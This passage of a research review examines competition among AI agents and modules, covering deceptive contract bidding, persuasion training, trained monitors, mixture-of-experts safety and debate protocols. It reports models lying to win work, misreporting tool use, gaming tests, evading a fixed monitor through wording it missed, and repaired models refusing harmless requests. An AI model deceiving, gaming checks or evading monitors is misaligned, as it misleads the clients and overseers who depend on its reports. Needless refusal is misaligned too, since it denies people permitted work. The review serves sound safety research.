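The arena in *Evolving Deception* gives bidders a reason to lie and a chance to get better at lying. It has 50 scenarios, each with a client and two contractors bidding against each other. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior developer needs 10 days but would charge $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, and each bidder alone knows its true price and schedule.

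The client, played by GPT-4o, picks a winner from the bidders' statements alone and is instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as auditor, sees the true profiles and counts false claims, but has no influence on who wins. The reported measures are the win rate, how many sessions contained any false claim, how many false claims each session contained, and what share of a bidder's turns included one.

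The table shows how agents performed before and after they reviewed a session and rewrote their own instructions. These agents had neither permission to lie nor instructions against it.

| Model | Contests won, before → after | Sessions with a falsehood | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 |
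| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 |

Deceivers won far more often after the rewrite, but they had been lying almost as much when they were losing. Something else must have improved too, perhaps the choice of lies or how the agents addressed the client's requirements. The opposing bidders won at most 4% of the initial contests, so the client apparently turned down both bidders most of the time, despite its instructions to name a winner. Some of the later gains may therefore come from agents learning to make an acceptable offer at all.

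The share of turns containing a falsehood also rose, but this measure is hard to trust. The starting figures come from contests in which each bidder speaks once, so the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of deceptive sessions, yet for Qwen3-Max 52% of turns and 88% of sessions are deceptive.

The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, but showing this would require following agents over many generations, and these agents rewrote their instructions only once. The paper also compares honest and deceptive strategies. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, the researchers told some agents to win without lying. Gemini then won every contest, but the auditor counted more than five false claims per session, above the usual level. These supposedly honest strategies transferred less well to new scenarios, where Qwen won 67% of contests, compared with 100% for its openly deceptive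 version. However, both versions may have been dishonest.

The client awards work based on promises, but it never sees the finished work and has no record of how earlier promises turned out, so honest components have no apparent advantage.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, went further and changed the models' weights. A small model, Qwen3 or Llama 3.1, each with eight billion parameters, writes two sales pitches for a product, two statements for a political candidate or two posts about a news story. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each choose the version they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to write the version the majority chose and to repeat the reasoning it used to write it. In one variant, the model also learns to predict what the audience thought of each message.

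Results for that variant appear below. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
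| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Harmful content increased in nine of their ten comparisons, all except Llama's social media posts. Although instructed to stay truthful, one trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description never mentioned silicone.

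The paper's most striking number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, so disinformation remained uncommon. The gain in persuasion seems real, though. Human readers preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation.

It is less certain that the false claims won people over. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to misrepresent the product but hardly won more often. Training a small model on its own writing might make it less accurate regardless of what the audience prefers. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages could test this, but El and Zou compare the trained models only with the originals.

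### A market without sales pitches

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) did include a control of this kind. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent calculated the difference between two products of five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for its answer, whether right or wrong. In one market, agents paid one unit per token they wrote. In another, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units. The simulation replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. In the control, it removed and copied agents at random.

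| | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy fell because the market charged for tokens and accurate answers take more of them. Agents that worked through the multiplication ran out of money, and those that survived had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents couldn't have schemed, because they made no pitches, remembered nothing and never learned how the market paid them.

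The fine shouldn't be credited with the whole rise in accuracy from 37% to 94%, because the control suggests that randomly rewriting the instructions may have improved accuracy by itself. The control's increase was not statistically significant, but the final gap between 94% with the fine and 67% in the control was significant.

### What carries over to a single AI system

Only two of these studies put rivals inside one system.

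| Study | Where the rivals were | How they could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* | One system | By reading earlier winning and losing plans |
| Zhou and colleagues | One system | Not at all |
| *Evolving Deception* | Simulated outside market | By rewriting their instructions once |
| El and Zou | Simulated outside market | Through training of their weights |
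| Pilgrim and colleagues | Simulated outside market | Through replacement of bankrupt agents |

A client in a market often has only the contractor's word to go on, but a developer can keep every component's record, test its work and change the judge when it makes mistakes. Bad work also harms the developer herself, whereas a seller who misleads customers passes much of the harm on to them.

But selection works the same way in both settings. A developer who fine-tuned components on the plans a jury preferred would be repeating El and Zou's procedure with the jury as the audience. If she kept whichever instructions gave the lowest bill, she would be running Pilgrim and colleagues' token market. The low rate of gaming in SALE and Agora is therefore weak evidence of how their bidders would behave once they learned from winning.

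### Can a track record keep bidders honest?

Calibration removes the advantage of predictable exaggeration. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.7 and 90% of the time when it reports 0.95. If it starts reporting 0.95 for everything, a fixed calibrator will estimate a 90% success rate even on work where the true rate is 70%. A calibrator that keeps updating will lower its estimate until a report of 0.95 indicates only the model's average success rate. Exaggeration then no longer helps the model win work, but its reports no longer show which jobs it is best at. This loss resembles the influence costs that firms suffer when headquarters has to discount every manager's forecast.

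Agora can update its calibration from recent results. Doing so raised its score on broad academic knowledge from 70.7% to 71.9%, but the researchers supplied the correct answers as feedback, which a developer often can't do. They didn't test bidders that exaggerate on purpose.

It may sometimes be better not to ask the bidders. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each system's answers to a set of multi-step questions matched the correct ones. Picking a model at random for each step scored 50.4, and the auction on stated confidence scored 51.4. Calibration raised the auction's score to 54.3. A simple router that ignored the models' stated confidence and used similarity to past questions scored 54.1.

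*IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) relies on observed performance in an outside market for AI services. An intermediary predicts each agent's speed, cost and quality from its past jobs and updates the prediction after each new one. In simulations, this helped cut the average cost of service by 35%. Clients still submit bids, and each pays for the loss it imposes on the others. This payment rule extends the second-price rule and gives clients a reason to report truthfully. According to the abstract, the mechanism ensures truthful reporting of capabilities, but the paper's analysis covers only the clients and assumes that agents report their costs honestly.

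### Paying for results and fining failures

A developer can also pay only when the work succeeds. Suppose a job pays 10 on success and an attempt costs the component 1. A component that expects to succeed with probability *p* gains from taking the job if 10*p* > 1, so even one with an 11% chance will promise whatever it takes to win. With a fine *F* for failure, it gains only if

*p* > (1 + *F*)/(10 + *F*).

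A fine of 10 keeps out components with less than a 55% chance of success, and a fine of 40 raises the threshold to 82%. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market with fines, agents broke even at 80% accuracy, and their average accuracy ended up above that.

A fixed fine discourages hopeless bids, but a component good enough to bid can still overstate its chances to beat a better one. The developer can discourage this by charging each bidder *S*(*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the probability it stated and *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The expected charge is lowest when *r* equals the true probability *p*, and an exaggeration adds *S*(*r* − *p*)² on average. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a component whose true chance is 60%. To beat a rival at 80%, it has to claim about 81%, which is unprofitable if *S* is above 23. To beat a rival at 65%, it needs to claim only 66%, and deterring that takes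 an *S* of about 278. Small exaggerations are therefore hard to prevent, though they also do less damage. To tell whether losing bidders exaggerated, the developer would have to run them too, at least on a sample of tasks.

All of this depends on recognizing when a component has succeeded. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One version of each task was neutral, and the other added an inducement to deceive, such as a reward, a threat, a conflict between goals or weak checking. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its use of tools in 2.2% of neutral tasks and 36.8% of tasks with an inducement. Across the nine models, the average rate of deception with an inducement was 37% in coding, where tests can check some of the work, 51% in reports on tool use and 87% in long projects. But components can also game tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often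 in coding (68%) than in reports on tool use (36%).

### Evaluators that learn too

If components keep learning to get past a judge, the judge may have to keep learning too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a monitor alongside the agent it watches. The agent earns a reward for apparent success. The monitor reads the full record of the agent's actions and earns a reward for exposing deception. A separate verifier model checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward only if the verifier upholds it.

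The experiment began with agents that earlier training had made deceptive, and compared the trained monitor with an otherwise identical one that stayed fixed. These are the results for the largest agent, Qwen3 with eight billion parameters.

| | Fixed monitor | Trained monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers when questioned about a hidden motive or mistake | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| Search tasks in which the agent used a forbidden source of answers | 24.8% | 0.0% |
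| Search tasks solved without it | 37.6% | 47.4% |
| Shopping tasks solved without restricted tools | 80.5% | 85.9% |

An agent learned to get around another fixed monitor, which only gave verdicts. Deception fell at first, then rose sharply once the agent found wording the monitor missed. A monitor that kept training could keep up with such changes even when it was weaker than the agent. With a three-billion-parameter monitor, the same agent answered deceptively 5.6% of the time.

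The monitor also wins by making claims, so it too has an incentive to exaggerate. Li and colleagues require it to quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A text search confirms that both quotations appear in the record before the verifier considers whether they support the accusation. When the researchers removed the text search, the verifier upheld about half of the monitor's false accusations. An agent has little incentive to stop cheating if it loses reward either way, and the agent in this test used the forbidden source in 99.9% of tasks.

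## Does competition between experts or modules inside one model make it safer?

Rewarding a monitor for catching an agent's mistakes gives it an incentive to look for them. The experts inside a mixture-of-experts model also compete, but none is rewarded for exposing another. Developers use experts mainly to save computation, so any safety benefit would have to be indirect. For example, competition might separate a model's behaviour into parts that developers can inspect and repair one at a time. A more ambitious proposal would give each module its own budget and reduce that budget when the module misbehaves.

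### How the router chooses

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, set out how a layer combines the experts that its router picks. The router keeps the *k* highest scores for each token and turns them into gate weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is

*y* = Σ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*),

where *x* is the model's internal representation of the token, *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is its gate weight. The weight is zero for every expert the router leaves out.

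If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2, the router keeps the top two. The standard formula makes each weight proportional to *e* raised to the score, so these two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Its router chooses 8 of 384 experts at a time, so each token uses about 3% of the parameters.

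### Why competition produces specialists

Experts can cooperate or compete, depending on how the training procedure measures their error. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, compared the two arrangements. Suppose the right answer is 10, expert A outputs 10, expert B outputs 4, and the gate weights them equally. One option is to blend the outputs first and then compare the blend with the answer *d*:

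*E* = (*d* − Σ *pᵢoᵢ*)²,

where *oᵢ* is an expert's output and *pᵢ* its weight. The blend is 7, so training pushes both experts upwards even though A was already right. A has to make up for B's mistake, and whenever B changes, A's target changes too. Training of this kind tends to use many experts on every case.

The other option is to compare each expert with the answer separately and average the errors:

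*E* = Σ *pᵢ*(*d* − *oᵢ*)².

A's error is now 0 and B's is 36. Training leaves A unchanged, corrects B, and raises A's weight because A's error is below the average of 18. Each expert has to produce the whole answer itself, so an expert that does well on one kind of input receives more inputs of that kind.

In their simulations, Jacobs and colleagues used a third formula that sharpens the competition:

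*E* = −log Σ *pᵢe*^(−(*d* − *oᵢ*)²/2).

Suppose A outputs 9 and B outputs 8. The second formula corrects B twice as much as A, because B is twice as far from the answer. The third corrects A more than twice as much as B, so the better expert improves faster.

Jacobs and colleagues tried this on four vowels spoken by 75 people. In one run, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, and two others handled the second pair. Mixtures of experts needed about half as many passes through the data as single networks of similar size, but were no more accurate in the end. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) used ten vowels and gave the gate the speaker's identity. The experts roughly divided the speakers into men, women and children without being given those categories.

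The experts in today's language models both compete and cooperate. They compete for a place among the top *k*, but the layer then combines the outputs of those chosen, and training adjusts them to reduce the error of the combined output.

### When a few experts take most of the input

In the vowel experiments, only two or three of the four or eight experts stayed in use. That did no harm on such a small task, but a large model would waste most of its parameters. Shazeer and colleagues found that the imbalance grows during training, because experts the router chooses more often train faster and are then chosen even more. In a model with 256 experts and no correction for this, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load. Adding balancing terms to the training loss cut that to 1.14 times the average, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell from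 39.8 to 35.6.

A common balancing loss, as Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) give it in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, is

*L* = α Σ *fᵢPᵢ*.

Here *fᵢ* is the load on expert *i* as a multiple of its fair share, *Pᵢ* is its average routing score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a router sends each of 100 tokens to one of four experts, and the loads are 70, 10, 10 and 10, so the values of *f* are 2.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If the average scores are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the sum of *fᵢPᵢ* is 1.72, compared with 1 when everything is equal. Training can't adjust the token counts directly, so it adjusts the scores that produce them. The penalty on the first expert's score is seven times as heavy as on any other, so training shifts tokens away from that expert.

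A large α keeps the loads even but makes the model worse at predicting text, because the balancing term conflicts with the main training objective. Wang and colleagues therefore propose adding a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses, instead of adding a term to the loss. After each batch of training text, the bias falls by 0.001 for overloaded experts and rises by 0.001 for underloaded ones.

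Suppose a token scores 0.62 for a busy expert and 0.58 for an idle one. If those scores stay the same, the bias adjustments close the gap by 0.002 per batch, and after 21 batches the idle expert gets the token. Its output is still weighted using 0.58, since the bias affects only which expert is chosen. In a model with a billion parameters, this method reduced the busiest expert's excess load from 72% to 4%, and perplexity improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. The method may not be enough by itself in other models. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes later work in which biases did better when paired with a weak balancing loss.

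Distributing tokens evenly among experts doesn't guarantee a useful division of labour, as Li points out. A router scores each expert by comparing the token with a set of numbers learned for that expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that a balancing loss made these sets nearly three times as similar to each other as bias adjustment did. The more similar the sets are, the less they help the router choose between experts.

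### How far the comparison with firms goes

Load balancing, which sends more input to underused experts, resembles a company's headquarters subsidizing its weak divisions. When a chief executive gives a weak division extra capital to keep its manager, the firm's output falls. But an idle expert may be weak only because it has had little training, in which case extra input improves it, and load balancing did help in Shazeer and colleagues' model.

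An expert gains nothing from receiving tokens, whereas a division manager enjoys a larger budget and an agent in an internal auction has its own wealth to lose. Training adjusts all the experts and the router to reduce one shared loss, even when that means making an expert less likely to be chosen. Because the experts have no separate aims, the economics of lobbying and sabotage doesn't apply to them. The model as a whole can still achieve a low loss in a way the developer didn't intend.

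### What do the experts specialize in?

If each expert handled a recognizable task, a developer could inspect a model one expert at a time. Researchers have disagreed about whether experts specialize in subjects such as law and biology or only respond to particular words and grammar.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, doubt that experts specialize by subject. They gave three models exam questions from nine areas. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received a large share of the routing weight, up to 70.5%, whatever the subject. They call such a group a standing committee. Disabling it in a single layer of one model cut correct answers from 39% to 12% or less, but they didn't test the effect of disabling other experts. They also recorded routing at the last token of each question by default. If the questions ended with similar wording, this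 would make routing look more similar across subjects than it is.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) collected the passages to which each expert contributed most. One language model described what each expert's passages had in common, and another used the description to predict whether the expert would be active on new passages. Most predictions were accurate. The experts' jobs were narrower than whole subjects. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another dealt with abbreviations from role-playing games.

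Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They examined neurons, the individual units inside each expert, and selected the 6.25% that contributed most on each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. The neurons for one domain were spread over experts that also held neurons for other domains, although the router tended to choose experts with more of the relevant neurons. An expert can therefore be active in every subject and do partly different work in each.

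A list of active experts is therefore a rough guide to what a model is doing. Herbst and colleagues advise against relying only on descriptions of experts to guarantee safety.

### Does safe behaviour sit in a few experts?

Ordinary safety training can improve a model's answers without correcting the experts responsible for the bad ones. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training partly changed the routes that harmful requests took through a model and left some of the responsible experts uncorrected. Restoring the original routing undid much of the improvement. The training loss measured only the answers, so training could improve them by rerouting requests. This resembles gaming, although no expert gained anything from it.

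Liang and colleagues then held the routing fixed while they retrained the responsible experts, about 10–15% of those in each layer. In a separate step, they trained the router to treat disguised harmful requests like undisguised ones. Almost all of the improvement now remained when they restored the original routing. Copying only the repaired experts into the original model raised its rate of harmless responses from 10% to 74%. This is good evidence that a limited set of experts has a large effect on whether the model responds harmlessly.

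The repair also made the models overcautious. After the broadest version of the training, one model refused 24% of harmless requests on sensitive-sounding subjects, up from 5%. Retraining the whole model led to refusal rates of at least 50%.

A developer who repairs a few experts can't assume that she has found every weakness. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that refusal is spread unevenly through a model and doesn't depend on a single mechanism. *SEAL* (2026) proposes a different defence, which is to place safety training in the shared experts that some models have. These experts process every token whatever the router chooses, so the training is harder to bypass.

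### Giving modules something to lose

Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes using competition inside a model to replace some safety training. Chai compares training on human judgments to a city that keeps order only by policing every interaction. A city with property rights and enforceable contracts needs fewer police because people are usually better off cooperating than fighting. Similarly, Chai argues, a developer should arrange a model's parts so that misaligned behaviour leaves them worse off than aligned behaviour.

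The design has five modules, called Exploration, Reasoning, Knowledge, Rules and Adaptation. They compete for limited computation, and modules that have performed well get more of it. A matrix called *W* records whether each module supports or restrains each of the others, and how strongly. For example, Rules might start with a restraining effect of 0.3 on Exploration, which training could later change. Chai also suggests giving every module at least 5% of the computation, which would limit any one module to 80%.

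Suppose a user asks a question and the easiest way to satisfy them is to make up a plausible answer. Knowledge detects that the answer conflicts with its stored facts and penalizes Adaptation, which helped take the shortcut. Rules penalizes Exploration, which produced the false content. Reasoning, which the shortcut bypassed, bids for more resources. Over many rounds, Chai argues, fabrication should become less worthwhile than honest work.

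People would still have to intervene at three levels. At the structural level, they decide which modules exist and should rarely change this. At the parametric level, they set the starting values of *W* and the penalties, and occasionally revise them. At the monitorial level, they continuously watch how the system divides its resources, without judging every answer. Chai lists three patterns that should worry them.

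| Pattern | What it may indicate |
|---|---|
| Rules' share stays close to zero | The system is losing its capacity to restrain itself |
| One module's share keeps growing while performance doesn't improve | Rent-seeking |
| *W* moves far from its starting values without a clear reason in the tasks | Drift away from the developer's design |

### Would the costs follow human values?

Chai reports no experiment, so the proposal's only support is its argument. That argument requires the Knowledge module to catch fabrications often enough for the penalty to deter them. Suppose the system gains 10 points for satisfying a user, but loses 4 points for the effort of producing an honest answer and 1 for a fabricated one. Fabrication scores higher unless the expected penalty is above 3 points. If Knowledge catches half of all fabrications, the penalty for each one caught has to be above 6.

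But Knowledge can only catch a fabrication that conflicts with something it has stored. A model is most likely to make something up on obscure questions, where Knowledge may have nothing stored, in which case the expected penalty is zero. If a stored fact is wrong, the penalty falls on the true answer.

The feedback that measures performance is a more serious problem. If users like confident fabrications, Knowledge's objections will lower the system's measured performance. Knowledge will then lose resources, and training will weaken its restraining entries in *W*. Chai criticizes training on human feedback because the learned reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want, but the same criticism applies to internal competition, which also needs a measure of performance. Chai acknowledges that the framework doesn't determine which values a developer should encode, and that modules may settle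 into a stable but useless pattern, such as giving only bland answers.

It is also unclear why a module would respond to a penalty. If one shared loss trains all five modules, none of them gains from protecting its own budget, and a penalty is just another term in the loss. The developer could instead reward each module for the resources it wins. Each module would then have an incentive to avoid penalties, but also to impress whoever measures performance, and the problems of rival divisions would return. The Rules module, for instance, could increase its share by reporting violations that never happened.

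The 5% floor guarantees that Rules gets some computation, but not that it influences other modules. If training reduced its entries in *W* to zero, Rules could detect every violation without being able to prevent any. Chai suggests that the restraining link from Rules to Exploration could be permanent, which would help if the link also had a minimum strength. Even then, the rerouting that Liang and colleagues found suggests that the model might learn to bypass the modules that Rules restrains.

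The warning sign for rent-seeking also misses modules that game the performance measure. Such a module will raise its share of resources and its measured performance together, so the pattern in the table will never appear. To catch it, the developer would need a second measure that isn't used to divide resources, like the answer key that Kenton and colleagues kept out of training.

To test the central claim, a developer could build three versions of the system with the same total computation: one in which training can change *W*, one in which *W* stays fixed, and one with no links between the modules. She would reward all three for user approval and separately count their fabrications. If Chai is right, both linked versions should fabricate less than the unlinked one. If only the version with a fixed *W* fabricates less, the restraint comes from the developer's settings, and competition has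 been weakening it.

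## Why should arguing rivals lead a weaker judge to the truth?

Opposing lawyers gain from exposing each other's mistakes because whatever damages one side's case helps the other's, whereas modules that train on one shared loss gain nothing by it. Economists worked out the conditions under which this kind of rivalry informs a judge well before anyone proposed it for AI, and those conditions also apply to AI debate.

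### When advocates bring out the facts

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies competing advocates who can hide evidence but can't forge it. Suppose a judge has to decide how much an insurer owes a homeowner for flood damage. The homeowner has receipts for £40,000 of repairs, and the insurer has dated photographs proving that £15,000 of the damage was there before the flood. A judge who takes everything at face value would award £40,000 if she heard only the homeowner, but the correct £25,000 if she heard both sides. She doesn't need to know beforehand that the photographs exist, or suspect the homeowner of leaving anything out.

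A shrewder judge might manage without the insurer. If she knows that the owner photographs his house every year, she can ask for the pictures and assume the worst if he doesn't produce them. An owner with nothing to hide will produce them, so a refusal shows that he is hiding something. Milgrom and Roberts show that one interested party can be enough when the judge reasons this way and knows what that party wants and what it could prove. But the overseer of a capable AI system often won't know what to ask for, and then a rival is more useful.

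Competition helps a naive judge only if the rivals' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever she is about to decide wrongly, at least one rival must prefer the correct decision and have the evidence to change her mind. A builder who hopes to do the repairs would also keep quiet about the photographs, and adding more builders with the same interest would not help.

Someone also has to look for the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole asked in *Advocates* (1999) whether one neutral investigator or two advocates would search harder. In their model, a decision maker keeps the status quo unless she sees evidence for moving one way or the other, and evidence for both cancels out. She can pay people only according to what she decides, not how hard they searched.

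Suppose that searching for evidence on one side costs 1 and succeeds 30% of the time. The judge could pay a single investigator whenever her decision departs from the status quo. If he searches one side, he has a 30% chance of being paid. If he searches both, he is paid only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search adds 12 percentage points to his chance of being paid, so he will run it only if the payment is at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3. On average, the judge then pays 3.5 for work that costs 2.

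She could instead hire two advocates and pay each one when she decides in his favor. If both search, each wins 21% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A payment of about 4.8 is enough to get each to search, so she pays each advocate 1 on average, or 2 in total. The difference between using one investigator and two advocates grows as searching gets easier. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, a second search lowers the single investigator's chance of payment from 60% to 48%, so no payment based on the decision will get him to search both sides.

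These advocates are no more honest than the neutral investigator, and each would hide evidence against his own side. The arrangement works because the opposing advocate has a reason to find that evidence. A developer who rewards two debaters according to the judge's verdict gives them the same incentives.

### Narrowing a large claim to one checkable step

Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, meets the condition about opposed interests by design, since one agent's gain is the other's loss. It still needs some verifiable evidence. For example, two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. An agent may show the judge a small part of a huge document or image, but Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if that part is genuine.

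Debate lets a judge check a claim that is far too large to verify directly. Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She must say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total. Bob then chooses which half to challenge, and they repeat the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Her claims for the two halves | What Bob challenges |
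|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but if her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob can challenge that half in each round. If her total is right, she can give correct counts in every round and Bob can't win. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a trillion numbers takes 40 rounds, and the judge only has to do addition and one primality test.

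Arguments about ordinary work can narrow in a similar way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding agent that proposes a large change to a program. A critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The agent defends the function by tracing its steps, and the critic objects to one step that relies on a library. The agent cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version number without reading the rest of the change.

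### How much could a judge settle this way?

Computer scientists call a method polynomial-time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time method and ask how much the method could settle with different amounts of help.

| What the judge hears | Questions she can settle | Class |
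|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Those she can answer herself | P |
| One agent's answer | Those with an answer she can check | NP |
| An answer and one objection | Those where she can check an answer against the best objection | Σ₂P |
| A debate that gets longer as the question does | Those a computer could solve in polynomial memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains far harder problems than P or NP. One example is working out who would win a game of Go of limited length with perfect play. Two perfect players can settle that by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score.

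Optimal play, however, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to N takes roughly √N steps, or about a million when N is a trillion. For all numbers of up to 60 digits, it takes about 10³⁰ steps, and a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need some 30,000 years. The judge would need only 200 rounds, but neither Alice nor Bob could play them optimally. Irving and colleagues therefore present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

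### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Limited computing power also gives a dishonest debater a way to win. She can break an easy question into sub-claims so hard that her opponent can't tell which one is false, even if he is certain that one is. Beth Barnes described this problem, called *obfuscated arguments*, in 2020, after it had arisen on its own in experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible divisors into 100 ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. Bob has run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its divisors, so he knows that one of her 100 claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, and no published method can do that for a number this large. He can only guess, and if he guesses right, he has to guess again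 when Alice splits that range into smaller ones. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either.

In this case Bob could win by taking the judge through the quick test instead. But he could lose when the only argument available looks like Alice's. If the judge ignores flaws that nobody can locate, a liar can win. Yet the judge can't simply side with Bob whenever he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because Alice would make exactly the same argument about a number that really was prime, and she would then lose despite being honest.

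This undermines the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Alice needs only a list of ranges to tell the lie, but Bob can't refute it without solving a problem that neither of them can solve.

### Writing everything down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras gave the earliest reply in *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2023). They require a debater to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, instead of splitting a claim into unexplained sub-claims. An opponent can then read the argument through, find a false step with a realistic amount of computing, and point the judge to it. The paper includes a proof that an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against a dishonest one with vastly more.

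The drawback is the length of the argument. If every claim rests on ten others, there are a million claims to write out six levels down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their later paper that the coding agent in the software example would have to explain in full how and why every piece of its code works. Alice's false argument about the 600-digit number would fail because she can't write out a check of every possible divisor, but for the same reason an honest Alice couldn't use that argument about a real prime.

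### Making the critic estimate

Prover–estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, goes back to splitting claims but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks he set too high or too low, and the debate continues on that one.

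Bob can give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no divisor. These probabilities imply one false claim on average, and one is enough to make Alice's conclusion false. To win, she has to show that one of his numbers is clearly wrong. But she doesn't know where the divisor is, so as far as she can tell, 99% is about right for every range. Bob now wins when neither side can locate the flaw.

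But he can also win when the number really is prime. All 100 claims are then true, so each of his probabilities is only one percentage point too low, and an error that small gives Alice almost no advantage. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims must not change the conclusion much.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a more stable argument. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Suppose she counts 66 of 99 papers in favour. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her majority. To cast real doubt on her conclusion, Bob would have to estimate that the 66 papers have, on average, about a 74% chance of being sound. If all 66 are in fact sound, Alice can pick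 any one of them and show that his estimate is far off.

An honest Alice can beat any Bob if she has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can solve. An honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, even if her argument is unstable, using not much more computation than she does. Instability can therefore cause the judge to reject a true claim, but should not cause the judge to accept a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable to distrust an argument that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgments.

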